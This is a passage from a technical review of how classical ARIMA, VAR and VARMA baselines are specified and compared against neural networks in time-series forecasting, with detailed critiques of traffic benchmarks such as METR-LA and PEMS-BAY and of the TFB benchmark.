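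An untuned "VARIMA" from Darts or tslearn is therefore a VAR(1) fitted to undifferenced data. If the largest eigenvalue of its coefficient matrix is 0.9, a deviation from the mean shrinks to roughly 8 per cent after 24 steps. On hourly data with a daily cycle, its forecasts 24 hours ahead would be close to the overall mean at every hour of the day. A paper that reports "VARIMA" without giving the orders may have tested only this default model.

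According to the Darts documentation, the model includes a constant when d = 0, but the code passes the unset trend option straight to VARMAX, so users should request a constant explicitly. Darts also has no option to raise the iteration limit above the statsmodels default of 50. For forecasting, a parameter search that stops early is a bigger problem than missing identification restrictions, because equivalent coefficients give identical forecasts.

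The default in fable is the most careful of the four because it uses Kronecker indices, although finding them reliably takes a large sample. Its model has no seasonal term, so users have to add calendar effects as external variables. tslearn can subtract from each observation the value one season earlier.

### How much of the past each model reads

The state of a Kalman filter depends on every earlier observation, while a network uses only its look-back window. The size of any advantage this gives the classical model depends on how quickly the influence of old observations fades. A VAR(1) uses only the latest reading of each series, far less than any network uses. Even with a moving-average eigenvalue of 0.95, less than 1 per cent of an error in the starting state remains after 96 steps, so a look-back window of that length contains nearly all the information the filter uses.

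A seasonal model can use observations older than those in a network's input window. On hourly data, a 96-step window covers only four days, so it excludes the value at the same hour one week earlier, which a seasonal ARIMA model with a weekly period uses directly.

In Darts, an evaluator can give the classical model the same history as the network by passing it only the last 96 readings as a new series. This works because Darts applies the fitted model to a new series without re-estimating its parameters and restarts the filter at the beginning of that series. But a forecaster with two years of records would not ignore them, so lengthening the network's window is usually the better solution.

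### Iterated and direct forecasts

Maximum likelihood fits a classical model to predict one step ahead, and longer forecasts come from repeating that step. Many networks instead learn to output all h steps at once, which is called direct forecasting. Iterating is more precise when the model is correct. For a long AR(1) series with φ1 = 0.5, the two-step forecast weight can be estimated by squaring the estimated coefficient or by separately regressing y(t+2) on y(t). The regression estimate has 75 per cent more variance.

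Direct forecasting can be much better than iterated forecasting when the model is wrong. Suppose y(t) = 0.8 y(t-2) + ε(t), where the errors have variance one. Neighbouring values are uncorrelated, so an AR(1) fitted to a long sample has a coefficient near zero. It therefore forecasts roughly the mean at every horizon, and its two-step error variance is about 2.8. A direct regression of y(t+2) on y(t) has a coefficient near 0.8 and an error variance of about 1. Real series rarely follow a low-order model exactly, and small errors in the model's dynamics can build up over 96 or more steps, so direct methods tend to do better at long horizons.

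A linear regression can forecast directly, without a network, by predicting each future step from the values in the look-back window. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, show that several popular linear forecasting models are equivalent to such a regression and have closed-form solutions. These solutions forecast better than the trained versions in 72 per cent of their test settings. Including this regression as a baseline separates the benefit of direct forecasting from that of a nonlinear network.

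### Squared errors, absolute errors and the time of day

ARIMA and VAR models forecast the mean, which can raise their MAE substantially on skewed data. Suppose the speed on a road is 61 in 95 per cent of periods and 41 in the rest, and the drops can't be predicted. Forecasting the mean, 60, gives an MAE of 1.9 and an MSE of 19. Forecasting the median, 61, gives an MAE of 1.0 and an MSE of 20. An analyst can correct much of this without refitting the model by adding the median validation error at each horizon to the forecasts.

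The ranking of models on the Weather dataset depends on the error measure. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, fitted a linear regression to each variable by least squares and compared it with several networks at h = 96. The regression had the lowest MSE, at 0.144, while seven nonlinear networks scored between 0.147 and 0.149. But its MAE of 0.209 was worse than those of all seven, which ranged from 0.195 to 0.203.

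Calendar variables such as time of day can matter more than these differences. Moretti and colleagues trained the same networks with and without them on Traffic, which holds hourly road occupancy from 862 sensors. Adding the variables reduced the MSE of PatchTST, a transformer that processes each series separately, from 0.383 to 0.355, and that of iTransformer, which also combines information across series, from 0.444 to 0.409. Crossformer, another transformer, did slightly worse with them. The original iTransformer used calendar variables and the original PatchTST did not, so comparing their published scores mixes the effects of inputs and architecture.

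A non-seasonal ARIMA model probably loses more without calendar variables than these networks do, because a network can often infer the time of day from the pattern in its window. VARMAX accepts calendar variables, and Darts can generate them. If the hour enters as a number from 0 to 23, a linear model can only fit its effect as a straight line from midnight to 11 pm. Separate indicators for each hour, or several pairs of sine and cosine terms, can describe both a morning and an evening peak.

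### Missing readings and failed fits

Some archives record failed sensors as zeros, which favours networks over classical models unless the zeros are corrected. Suppose an ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ1 = -0.5 is forecasting a steady speed of 60 when one false zero arrives. Its next three one-step forecasts are 30, 45 and 52.5. If the zero is coded as missing, the filter skips it and keeps forecasting 60. False zeros also distort estimation, because each contributes a squared innovation of 3,600, as much as 400 ordinary errors of 3. Networks are less affected because they can learn that an isolated zero carries no information, and their training code often leaves such values out of the loss.

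Software can remove the Kalman filter's advantage in handling missing data. When d = 1, Darts deletes every time step at which the change from the previous step is missing in any series. With 20 series that each miss 1 per cent of their readings at random, this removes a third of the time steps. Using statsmodels directly or fitting the model in levels is safer.

Leaving failed fits out of an average favours the method that failed, especially if it fails on the hardest series. Suppose a model has an MSE of 0.5 on 18 series and fails on two, where the fallback forecast has an MSE of 2.0. Its average is 0.5 without the failures and 0.65 with them. But including failures can make an average meaningless. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) trained each network from three random starts on 14 datasets. TimeMixer, a network that combines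 several time scales, diverged on exchange rates. Its MSE over all the datasets was 0.76 with the best start for each dataset and 2,408 with the average of the three starts.

Reporting the number of failures separately avoids both problems. The results table of *fev-bench* (2025), a broad forecasting benchmark, does this in its own column. For a classical baseline, the evaluator can also specify a fallback forecast in advance, such as the value from one week earlier, and score it wherever a fit fails.

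### How far the protocol moves the rankings

The final version of *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on 14 datasets. The search for good settings involved training about 5,000 networks. The study concludes that slight changes to the setup or the error measure can overturn the belief that each new model improves on earlier ones.

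The 2025 version compares five models and gives examples of such changes. Dropping one dataset of brain signals narrowed the range of average MSEs from 0.57–0.80 to 0.48–0.51 for the four models that had not diverged. The choice of horizons also affected which model ranked first. The next table shows the average MSE on six datasets with one of the four horizons left out. DLinear is a linear model that forecasts the trend and the remainder separately, and TimeXer is another transformer.

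| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| 336 | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

Three different models come first, depending on the row. The three models other than DLinear are nearly tied in most rows, so their order there means little. DLinear's win is larger but looks accidental. The four averages imply that its MSE was 0.68 at 336 steps and only 0.47 at 720, although forecasting further ahead is normally harder. One or two bad fits at 336 steps probably explain why removing that horizon helped DLinear so much.

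Tuning also had a large effect. Brigato and colleagues reduced DLinear's MSE on Weather at h = 96 from 0.198 to 0.168, or 15 per cent, by searching over settings that included the look-back window. Several earlier papers had reported 0.195 or 0.196 for DLinear with settings shared by all models. A new network's MSE could therefore be 10 per cent lower than the published baseline and still be higher than that of a tuned DLinear.

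The 2025 comparison, which includes a sixth model by its own authors, found no significant difference in average rank (p = 0.95). With only 14 datasets, such a test can miss moderate differences, so this does not show that the models are equally good. The comparison shows that rankings among recent networks are fragile, but it includes no ARIMA or VAR model, so it does not show how a classical model would rank.

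Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned the look-back window for every model, choosing from 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 steps, and averaged the results over five random starts. On Weather, Crossformer beat TimeMixer when both used 96 steps but lost when both used 336. For models that treat each series separately, tuning selected 96 steps in only 11 per cent of cases. For models that combine series, it selected 96 or 192 steps in 55 per cent. The common practice of fixing the window at 96 steps therefore disadvantages models that treat series separately.

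An earlier version of the paper by Abdelmalak and colleagues describes published comparisons in which models had input windows of different lengths. DLinear used 336 time steps when it was first compared with transformers that used 96. A later method, IRPA, used up to 3,600 steps, while its baselines still used 96.

With tuned windows, the version of a network that treated each series separately beat the version that combined them in 21 of 28 comparisons on seven standard datasets. Three of the 28 were decided by default because one version ran out of memory. Separate treatment won one of these and lost two, so the score without them is 20 to 5. Small differences in the paper's summary tables deserve caution. For example, the series-combining TimeMixer is listed with an average MSE of 0.260 on the Electricity dataset, but its scores at the four horizons average 0.176.

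The result also depends on the datasets. On six simulated chaotic systems, whose variables strongly influence one another, the combining versions won 18 of 24 comparisons. DLinear, which forecasts each series separately, came last on five of the six. Abdelmalak and colleagues measured how much the past of one series helps predict another with an F-statistic, which is close to one when that past does not help. With 96 lags, the average F-statistic was 88.5 for the chaotic systems and 1.4 for the standard datasets. A VAR should therefore gain little over separate autoregressions on the standard datasets, and a weak score there is little evidence of how well it would forecast closely linked series.

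Benchmarking practice is changing slowly. *Most-Recent Anchoring with Recurrent Ordering for Time Series Forecasting* (October 2026) selects the look-back window for each dataset and horizon in its long-term tests but fixes it at 96 in its traffic tests. It also takes its baseline results from earlier papers, which Moretti and colleagues advise against unless the setups are identical.

### A fair baseline for 20 series and for 200

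Consider two datasets, one with 20 series and one with 200, each with two years of hourly readings and clear daily and weekly cycles. The task is to forecast the next 24 hours. Each dataset has 17,520 time steps, of which 12,264 are for training, 1,752 for validation and 3,504 for testing. The following checklist applies to both:

1. Code gaps as missing, and look for zeros that stand for failed sensors.
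2. Give every model the same calendar information. For the linear models, estimate an average for each of the 168 hours of the week from the training data. Subtract it before fitting and add it back to the forecasts.
3. Score the simple forecasts first: the last value, the value one week earlier and the average for that hour of the week.
4. Choose lags, differencing and penalties by validation error over all 24 steps. Allow the classical models as many trials as the networks.
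5. Hold the chosen parameters fixed, run the filter through the test data and forecast from every origin. Keep the last test windows even if they do not fill a batch.
6. Use the value one week earlier wherever a fit fails, and report how often this happened.
7. Report the orders, the penalty, the software version, and the MSE and MAE at several horizons.

The number of series mainly affects which models to fit in step 4. The percentages in the table are rough estimates of how much coefficient errors add to the one-step error variance under plain least squares.

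| Model | 20 series | 200 series |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ARIMA models | 20 fits | 200 fits, which can run in parallel |
| VAR(3), lag coefficients per equation | 60 (0.5%) | 600 (5%) |
| VAR(24), lag coefficients per equation | 480 (4%) | 4,800 (at least 39%) |
| VARMA(1,1), coefficients and error (co)variances | 1,010 | 100,100 |

For 20 series, the analyst can fit separate ARIMA models by exact likelihood and VARs with up to 24 lags by least squares. A VARMA(1,1) is also feasible, and the parameter search might take about 15 minutes under ideal conditions. The search should start from regression estimates and use an identified form, such as the echelon form or the diagonal moving-average form. These forms fix some coefficients at zero, and statsmodels cannot enforce invertibility under that restriction, so the analyst has to check the moving-average eigenvalues after fitting. If the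 search does not converge or the VARMA does no better than the VAR on the validation data, the VAR is the baseline to report.

An unrestricted VARMA is not a realistic baseline for 200 series. Separate ARIMA models still take little compute, and direct linear regressions on each series' last 168 hours take even less. To use information from other series, the analyst can fit a VAR with a penalty on its coefficients. If the locations are known, the analyst can instead let each series depend only on itself and its five nearest neighbours, which needs 18 lag coefficients per equation with three lags.

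The penalty needs tuning too. *SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the activity of many brain cells at once, first ran a linear model with about 7,000 inputs per cell and a very small fixed penalty. The model fitted the training data perfectly, but its forecasts had a correlation of -0.015 with the validation data. Tuning the penalty raised the model's main score, also a correlation, to 0.023, still far below the networks' 0.43 to 0.50. The tuned result is much better evidence that the networks found something the linear model could not, because the untuned result reflected a bad setting.

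## The ARIMA and VAR baselines of traffic forecasting

In road-traffic forecasting, an untuned ARIMA model and a small VAR from a single paper became the standard classical baselines. *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the DCRNN network and compared it with several simpler methods. The paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and its two datasets became the usual test for new traffic models. Other researchers were still reprinting its ARIMA and VAR forecast errors in 2026.

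### DCRNN and its data

DCRNN represents the sensors on a road network as a graph. The link between two sensors is stronger the shorter the road distance between them, and sensors farther apart than a threshold have no link. To update the value at one sensor, the network takes a weighted sum of the readings there and at sensors a few links upstream and downstream. It learns one weight for each combination of direction and number of links, and uses the same weights at every sensor. A few shared weights therefore replace the 42,849 entries in a VAR coefficient matrix for 207 sensors. The weighted sums feed a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. One half of this network processes recent readings, and the other half produces the forecasts, using each forecast as input to the next.

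The first dataset, METR-LA, contains speeds from the 207 Los Angeles highway sensors of the earlier examples, recorded between March and June 2012. PEMS-BAY contains speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2017. Both store five-minute averages. Li and colleagues used the usual split of 70, 10 and 20 per cent, which leaves a test period of about 24 days for METR-LA. *A Global-Local Graph Attention Network for Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 8.1 per cent of readings are missing in METR-LA and 0.003 per cent in PEMS-BAY.

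### What ran as ARIMA and VAR

The ARIMA baseline, which Li and colleagues describe as an ARIMA model with Kalman filter, has orders (3,0,1) and comes from statsmodels. Since d = 0, it does no differencing and is an ARMA(3,1). It predicts the speed at a sensor from that sensor's last three readings, which cover 15 minutes, and the model's last forecast error. It has no seasonal part and uses no data from other sensors. The VAR baseline, also from statsmodels, has three lags, so it predicts from the last 15 minutes of readings at all the sensors. It does not use the time of day.

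Li and colleagues tuned the neural networks with an automated search on the validation data. They report one fixed set of orders for the ARIMA and one for the VAR. Their historical average is the mean speed at the same time on the same weekday over the previous four weeks, so its error doesn't depend on the horizon. The table shows the METR-LA results at 15, 30 and 60 minutes.

| Model | MAE | RMSE |
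|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 4.16 / 4.16 / 4.16 | 7.80 / 7.80 / 7.80 |
| ARIMA(3,0,1) | 3.99 / 5.15 / 6.90 | 8.21 / 10.45 / 13.23 |
| VAR(3) | 4.42 / 5.41 / 6.52 | 7.89 / 9.13 / 10.11 |
| DCRNN | 2.77 / 3.15 / 3.60 | 5.38 / 6.45 / 7.59 |

### Losing to the historical average

For forecasts an hour ahead, the ARIMA's MAE is 66 per cent higher than that of the historical average, which doesn't use any of that day's readings. The ARIMA does worse because it doesn't account for the weekly cycle. Suppose a sensor's speed averages 60 over the whole week but only 35 at 5.30 on Wednesday afternoons, and it reads 62 at 4.30 one Wednesday. A stationary ARIMA model's forecasts can only move from the recent readings towards 60, so its forecast for 5.30 is about 61, while the historical average gives 35. A linear regression that includes the time of the week can avoid most of this error.

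Li and colleagues instead argue that the networks lead at long horizons because the dependence between present and future speeds becomes increasingly nonlinear as the horizon grows. Their results don't require that explanation. At a one-hour horizon on METR-LA, the historical average also beats all of their neural networks except DCRNN. Its MAE is 4.16, against 4.37 for an LSTM, a common recurrent network, and 4.49 for a simple feed-forward network.

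A second problem with the ARIMA is that its RMSE on METR-LA is higher than the historical average's even at 15 minutes, when recent readings should be most useful. On PEMS-BAY, its RMSE at that horizon is much lower than the historical average's, 3.30 against 5.59. Missing data may explain the difference. Li and colleagues exclude missing values from the scores, but they report only the ARIMA's orders and software, so the program may have treated missing readings as speeds of zero.

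### How the figures spread

Comparing results tables across papers can show whether later authors refitted these models. Matching ARIMA figures are weak evidence of copying, because the same software fitting the same model to the same data gives the same errors. But neural networks start from random weights, so two training runs seldom agree to two decimals throughout a table. If the network rows also match, the later authors almost certainly copied the figures.

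*Fast Temporal Wavelet Graph Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) includes six baselines from the DCRNN paper, two of them neural networks. All 108 entries for the two datasets match the DCRNN paper's 2017 table, apart from rounding. But the appendix describes the models differently, giving the orders (3,0,1) to the VAR and none to the ARIMA. A VAR has only one order, so taken literally, the entry would mean a VARMA(3,1), which is impractical to estimate for 207 sensors. Nguyen and colleagues also report using 10 per cent of the data for testing, rather than the 20 per cent used in the DCRNN paper. If that is correct, their new network and the ARIMA were tested on different periods.

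Zhang's tables contain the same ARIMA, VAR and historical-average figures. Three entries for other baselines differ slightly from the original: 5.06 instead of 5.05, 5.1 instead of 5.18, and 8.96 instead of 8.69. The last has two digits swapped, which can happen when someone retypes a table. DCRNN's MAE on PEMS-BAY at 15 minutes is 1.31 instead of 1.38, so Zhang compares a newer DCRNN result with the old ARIMA result. Zhang also describes the historical average as an average for the same time of day, which would mix Sundays with Mondays.

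Other authors are more open about copying results. In *Residual Correction in Real-Time Traffic Forecasting*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022) retrained DCRNN and three other networks but marked the ARIMA row as taken from the original work. In *Spatiotemporal Forecasting of Traffic Flow using Wavelet-based Temporal Attention*, Jakhmola, Panja and colleagues (2024) repeat the original ARIMA and VAR settings correctly and state that some baseline results come from earlier papers, without specifying which. Two of their three datasets are not in the DCRNN paper, so the ARIMA results for those must come from elsewhere.

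The most confusing label appears in *GKNet* (2025), which lists "v-ARIMA", a vector ARIMA model using a Kalman filter, among its baselines for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY. Taken literally, the label means a vector model, which the Los Angeles paper never ran, but it could also refer to the usual one-series ARIMA. Without the model's orders and number of coefficients, the label is not evidence that anyone fitted a vector model to these data.

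Later papers also repeat a mistake about the dates of the PEMS-BAY dataset. Li and colleagues describe it as six months of data from 1 January to 31 May 2017, which is five months. The dataset has 52,116 time steps, exactly one hour short of 181 days. That fits a period ending on 30 June, with an hour lost when the clocks went forward. Nguyen, Kim, Jakhmola and their colleagues, and Zhang, all give both the six months and the 31 May end date.

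The datasets remain in use. The traffic model *SIMBAD* (November 2026) improves on the best baselines by an average of 2.91 per cent on PEMS-BAY but does relatively poorly on METR-LA. Gains of that size are much smaller than the differences caused by how a baseline is specified.

### Subtracting the weekly average

Rodrigues (2022), in *On the importance of stationarity, strong baselines and benchmarks in transport prediction*, tested how far a simple linear method could go if it knew the time of the week. He collected nine datasets from eight recent papers with public code and kept each paper's division between training and test data. His method has three steps:

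1. Average the training data for each sensor at each time of the week, treating holidays as Sundays.
2. Subtract this average from every reading, and regress each remainder on the ones just before it.
3. Forecast the remainder and add the weekly average back.

In the Wednesday example, if the sensor's average at 4.30 is 58, the reading of 62 is 4 above normal. If half of that difference typically remains an hour later, the forecast for 5.30 is 35 + 2 = 37. The regression is an ordinary autoregression with one model per sensor, so it uses no information from neighbouring roads. Rodrigues reports that it takes seconds to compute and needs no tuning.

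The next table compares it with the original ARIMA and two versions of DCRNN. The last row is for the DCRNN that Kim and colleagues retrained with squared error as the loss. Each cell gives results at 15, 30 and 60 minutes.

| Model | METR-LA MAE | METR-LA RMSE | PEMS-BAY MAE | PEMS-BAY RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(3,0,1) | 3.99 / 5.15 / 6.90 | 8.21 / 10.45 / 13.23 | 1.62 / 2.33 / 3.38 | 3.30 / 4.76 / 6.50 |
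| Weekly average and regression | 3.28 / 3.68 / 4.02 | 5.71 / 6.60 / 7.32 | 1.54 / 1.91 / 2.22 | 2.93 / 3.83 / 4.45 |
| DCRNN, original | 2.77 / 3.15 / 3.60 | 5.38 / 6.45 / 7.59 | 1.38 / 1.74 / 2.07 | 2.95 / 3.97 / 4.74 |
| DCRNN, squared-error training | 3.17 / 3.53 / 4.02 | 5.53 / 6.33 / 7.32 | 1.40 / 1.79 / 2.21 | 2.80 / 3.87 / 4.81 |

At the one-hour horizon, the weekly average and regression together remove 87 per cent of DCRNN's MAE advantage over the ARIMA on METR-LA, and 89 per cent on PEMS-BAY. At 15 minutes on METR-LA, they remove 58 per cent. On PEMS-BAY, the linear method has a lower RMSE than the original DCRNN at every horizon, although the difference at 15 minutes is under 1 per cent. DCRNN's MAE is 7 to 16 per cent lower throughout.

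Part of this split between the two measures probably comes from training. The linear method is fitted by least squares, which favours it on RMSE. Li and colleagues trained their competing networks on absolute error, and DCRNN's scores look like those of a network trained the same way. When Kim and colleagues trained DCRNN on squared error, its MAE was higher in all six cases and its RMSE was lower in four, though their different implementation may account for some of the change. On METR-LA, their version's scores are identical to the linear method's at an hour but better at 15 and 30 minutes.

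Even the historical average depends on how it is computed. Rodrigues averaged over all the training weeks and obtained an MAE of 2.58 on PEMS-BAY, 10 per cent below the 2.88 in the DCRNN paper. On METR-LA the two MAEs are nearly equal, at 4.19 and 4.16 respectively.

The linear method's results on the other seven datasets were mixed but mostly good. It beat every competitor listed for Seattle traffic speeds and Shenzhen taxi speeds. On South Korean city roads, it beat DCRNN but lost to the newest graph network. For hourly bicycle flows in New York, the proposed network was better one hour ahead, but the linear method was better three hours ahead. Rodrigues selected papers with public code and data, so the sample may not represent the whole field.

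While reproducing these papers, Rodrigues also found that some "ARIMA" baselines were ARIMA(1,0,0), or AR(1), models. Some "historical averages" were averages of the last few observations, with no weekly pattern. Such a baseline differs from the one with the same name in the DCRNN paper, so readers can't compare their results.

### The 2026 audit

Martin, Heilig and colleagues (August 2026), in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, fitted stronger linear models to nine datasets commonly used to test graph neural networks. For the six traffic datasets, they used autoregressions on the last 12 readings, which cover an hour. They fitted a separate regression for each sensor and each of the 12 forecast steps, or 2,484 regressions for METR-LA, with a penalty tuned on the validation data. A second version adds sine and cosine terms for the time of day,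 because graph networks normally receive this as an input.

The ARIMA orders for the three smaller datasets came from an automatic search. The search kept p + d within the length of the networks' input window to give both kinds of model the same history. The histories don't quite match when q is above zero, because past errors carry information from before the window.

A linear model had the lowest error on Chickenpox, one of the small datasets. The dataset contains weekly case counts for 20 areas, which the standard software library supplies as first differences. An ARIMA model with yearly seasonal terms had an MSE of 0.728, compared with 0.779 for the best graph network. The comparison favours the ARIMA because most of the networks had no yearly terms, and without those terms the ARIMA's MSE rose to 0.827. On the original counts, the seasonal ARIMA again had the lowest error, 0.510, slightly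 below DCRNN's 0.525.

On WikiMaths, a dataset of daily visits to 1,068 Wikipedia pages, a seasonal ARIMA scored 0.479, which was better than an LSTM and one graph network but 11 per cent worse than the best graph network, at 0.431. On PedalMe, a dataset of bicycle deliveries, the linear models did clearly worse, with a best score of 1.556 against 0.714 for a graph network. PedalMe's ranking deserves little weight, because the dataset covers only 36 weeks and the test period is the last tenth of them.

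The traffic results below are MAE averaged over all 12 steps. The last four datasets measure traffic volume, not speed, so their errors are on a different scale. Graph WaveNet is a graph network that learns some of the links between sensors from the data. Its scores and those of the best published model come from an earlier benchmark.

| Dataset | AR(12) | AR(12) with time of day | LSTM without neighbours | Graph WaveNet | Best published |
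|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 4.10 | 3.75 | 3.38 | 3.03 | 2.88 |
| PEMS-BAY | 2.25 | 2.07 | 1.73 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| PEMS03 | 21.60 | 17.08 | 16.40 | 14.59 | 14.59 |
| PEMS04 | 27.79 | 22.01 | 20.64 | 18.80 | 18.32 |
| PEMS07 | 31.54 | 24.52 | 22.92 | 20.44 | 19.49 |
| PEMS08 | 22.42 | 17.90 | 16.85 | 14.67 | 14.10 |

Adding the time of day cuts the linear model's error by 8 or 9 per cent on the two speed datasets and by 20 to 22 per cent on the four volume datasets. Martin and colleagues put the remaining gap to the graph networks at 15 to 35 per cent, which is fairly large, but not all of it comes from the links between sensors. The small LSTM uses no data from neighbouring sensors, yet it closes between 28 and 70 per cent of the gap to Graph WaveNet. The choice of measure also affects the gap, since the linear models minimise squared error and the table gives only absolute error.

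A weekly profile would probably narrow the gap further. The audit's linear models account for the time of day but not the day of the week, so they treat Sunday morning like Monday morning. Rodrigues's results on PEMS04 provide a fairly direct check because he used the same data and also averaged over 12 steps. His method, which uses a weekly average, has an MAE of 20.03. This is 9 per cent lower than the MAE of the audit's best linear model, and also lower than that of its LSTM. The gap to Graph WaveNet falls from 17 to 7 per cent. Rodrigues estimated the weekly average on the validation data as well as the training data, which may account for a little of the improvement.

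Martin and colleagues suggest that graph networks do well on traffic because traffic sensors behave alike, so one set of shared weights suits them all. As support, they regress the performance gap on four properties of each dataset and get an R² of 0.83, which falls to 0.59 after adjustment for the number of predictors. Those two values imply only eight data points, too few to separate the effects of four properties.

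### Correcting the linear model's errors

The audit also combines the two kinds of model. The linear model forecasts first, then a network takes that forecast and the linear model's recent errors as input and predicts the forecast's error. The final forecast is the sum of the two outputs. This leaves the network to model whatever the regression missed, such as nonlinear effects and the influence of other sensors.

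With Graph WaveNet as the second stage, the errors on the four volume datasets are 14.38, 18.46, 20.21 and 13.95, which are 1 to 5 per cent lower than the published errors of Graph WaveNet alone. On METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, the combined models are about 1 per cent worse. In Martin and colleagues' own table, the combination has the lowest error on only two of the six datasets, PEMS03 and PEMS08, which doesn't support their claim that the corrected networks consistently beat other models. The comparison also lacks a run of Graph WaveNet alone under the same conditions, so ordinary differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gains.

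On the smaller datasets, correction helped the LSTM more than the graph network. On WikiMaths, an ARIMA first stage lowered the LSTM's error from 0.504 to 0.457 but slightly raised the graph network's, from 0.443 to 0.446. On Chickenpox, an LSTM that corrected the seasonal ARIMA had the best result, 0.713. On PedalMe, correction made both networks worse.

Kim and colleagues found that the errors of neural networks that forecast traffic are correlated over time and between neighbouring sensors, so past errors help to predict future ones. The moving-average terms of an ARIMA model use the same kind of information. Their correction is a second, smaller network that takes past errors as input. On METR-LA at 15 minutes, it reduced the MAE of STGCN, a graph network, from 3.33 to 2.98 and that of DCRNN from 3.17 to 3.05, while Graph WaveNet stayed at 2.88. Giving STGCN more parameters or a longer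 input window did not produce the same improvement, so its gain seems to come from using the past errors.

### The missing vector model

Rodrigues fit every sensor separately, as did Martin and colleagues, so neither study shows what a linear model could achieve with both a weekly profile and readings from neighbouring sensors. The VAR in the DCRNN paper used neighbouring readings without a weekly profile, and the later linear models that included a profile did not use those readings.

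There is some reason to expect a gain, because the original VAR had a lower RMSE than the original ARIMA at every horizon on both datasets. On METR-LA, it was 4 per cent lower at 15 minutes and 24 per cent lower at an hour. RMSE is the more suitable measure here because both methods aim to minimise squared error. The gain may shrink after subtracting a weekly average, which removes the rush-hour pattern that all the sensors share. In the traffic data, Martin and colleagues found that a sensor's readings have a fairly small correlation with its neighbours' past readings after allowing for its own past, but that this correlation persists over many lags.

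The system is small enough for such a test. A VAR(3) of METR-LA has 622 unknowns per equation and about 24,000 training steps, so coefficient errors should add under 3 per cent to the one-step error variance. Limiting each sensor's equation to the last 12 readings from that sensor and five neighbours would leave 72 lag coefficients and reduce the increase to about 0.3 per cent. Missing readings are a bigger difficulty on METR-LA, because ordinary least squares needs a complete set of inputs at every step.

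The audit comes closest to a vector model in its simulations. Martin and colleagues generated 500 time steps for 50 nodes, each of which depends linearly on its own past and that of three neighbours. When the neighbours act with a delay of one step, this is a VAR(1). They calculated the lowest possible error with and without the neighbours, then measured each graph network's improvement over an ARIMA model as a share of the difference. When the coefficients on a node's own past varied, DCRNN's share averaged 75 per cent. T-GCN, a simpler graph network, did much worse than the ARIMA when they varied the neighbours' delay from one to ten steps. Giving it separate weights for a node's own past largely fixed this.

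They did not fit a VAR to these simulated data. At a delay of one step, a regression of each node on the last values of itself and its three neighbours has the correct form and only four coefficients. With 338 training steps, its error variance should be about 1 per cent above the minimum. Comparing the networks with this regression would show whether they fall short because the problem is hard or because of how they learn it.

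Moving-average terms have also not been tested on the traffic data with a proper seasonal profile. A full VARMA is impractical for 207 sensors, but separate ARMA models of the deviations from the weekly average are feasible. An analyst could fit them by exact likelihood with the gaps in METR-LA coded as missing, and handling missing data is the Kalman filter's clearest advantage over least squares. Neither Rodrigues nor Martin and colleagues report such a model, so the baseline known as "ARIMA with Kalman filter" has not yet been compared with these networks in a form that suits the data.

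## Classical baselines in broad benchmarks and against pretrained models

Traffic datasets have hundreds of series and strong daily cycles, so a classical model without a seasonal profile is at a disadvantage. Such models may do better on shorter or less seasonal data. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested classical methods and neural networks together on a much wider range of data. It described a "stereotype bias" in the field, in which researchers proposing new networks often assumed that traditional methods could not compete and left them out of comparisons.

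### Fourteen methods on 25 datasets

The multivariate part of the benchmark compares 14 methods, including a VAR and a linear regression on past values. The 25 datasets come from ten domains and have between 5 and 2,000 series each. Each dataset is tested at four horizons, which gives 100 comparisons. The VAR had the lowest MAE in three comparisons and the lowest MSE in one.

The table shows ten of the datasets at their shortest horizon, which is 24 steps for NASDAQ, NYSE, influenza, FRED-MD, Covid-19 and Wike2000, and 96 steps for the others. Errors are in units of each series' standard deviation.

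| Dataset | N | T/N | VAR, MAE | Best other method, MAE | VAR's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ, daily stock data | 5 | 249 | 0.462 | NLinear, 0.522 | 1 |
| NYSE, daily stock data | 5 | 249 | 0.279 | NLinear, 0.283 | 1 |
| Wind, energy data | 7 | 6,953 | 0.620 | linear regression, 0.583 | 4 |
| Influenza, weekly | 7 | 138 | 1.012 | PatchTST, 0.835 | 5 |
| PEMS04, road traffic | 307 | 55 | 0.313 | Crossformer, 0.224 | 9 |
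| ETTm1, electricity | 7 | 8,229 | 0.678 | PatchTST and three others, 0.343 | 13 |
| Traffic, road occupancy | 862 | 20 | 1.056 | PatchTST, 0.271 | 13 |
| FRED-MD, US economy | 107 | 7 | 44.5 | NLinear, 0.931 | 14 |
| Covid-19, daily | 948 | 1.5 | 7.056 | PatchTST, 0.042 | 13 |
| Wike2000, web data | 2,000 | 0.4 | 5.624 | PatchTST, 1.023 | 13 |

The NASDAQ result is the best known, but its test period has only about 249 days, enough for ten non-overlapping 24-day windows. The VAR's lead also disappears at longer horizons. At 36 days it still has the lowest MAE, 0.653 against 0.656 for NLinear, but a higher MSE. At 48 and 60 days it ranks sixth and eighth by MAE.

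Stock prices are close to random walks, which may explain this pattern. Least squares slightly underestimates how persistent a random walk is. With 1,000 observations and an estimated mean, the estimated AR(1) coefficient averages about 0.995 instead of 1. With that coefficient, the forecast moves 12 per cent of the way back to the mean after 24 steps and 28 per cent after 60. NLinear avoids most of this error by subtracting the last value from its input and adding it back to its forecast. None of the 14 methods repeats the last value as its forecast, so the benchmark cannot show whether the VAR improved on that rule.

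### How the VAR was specified

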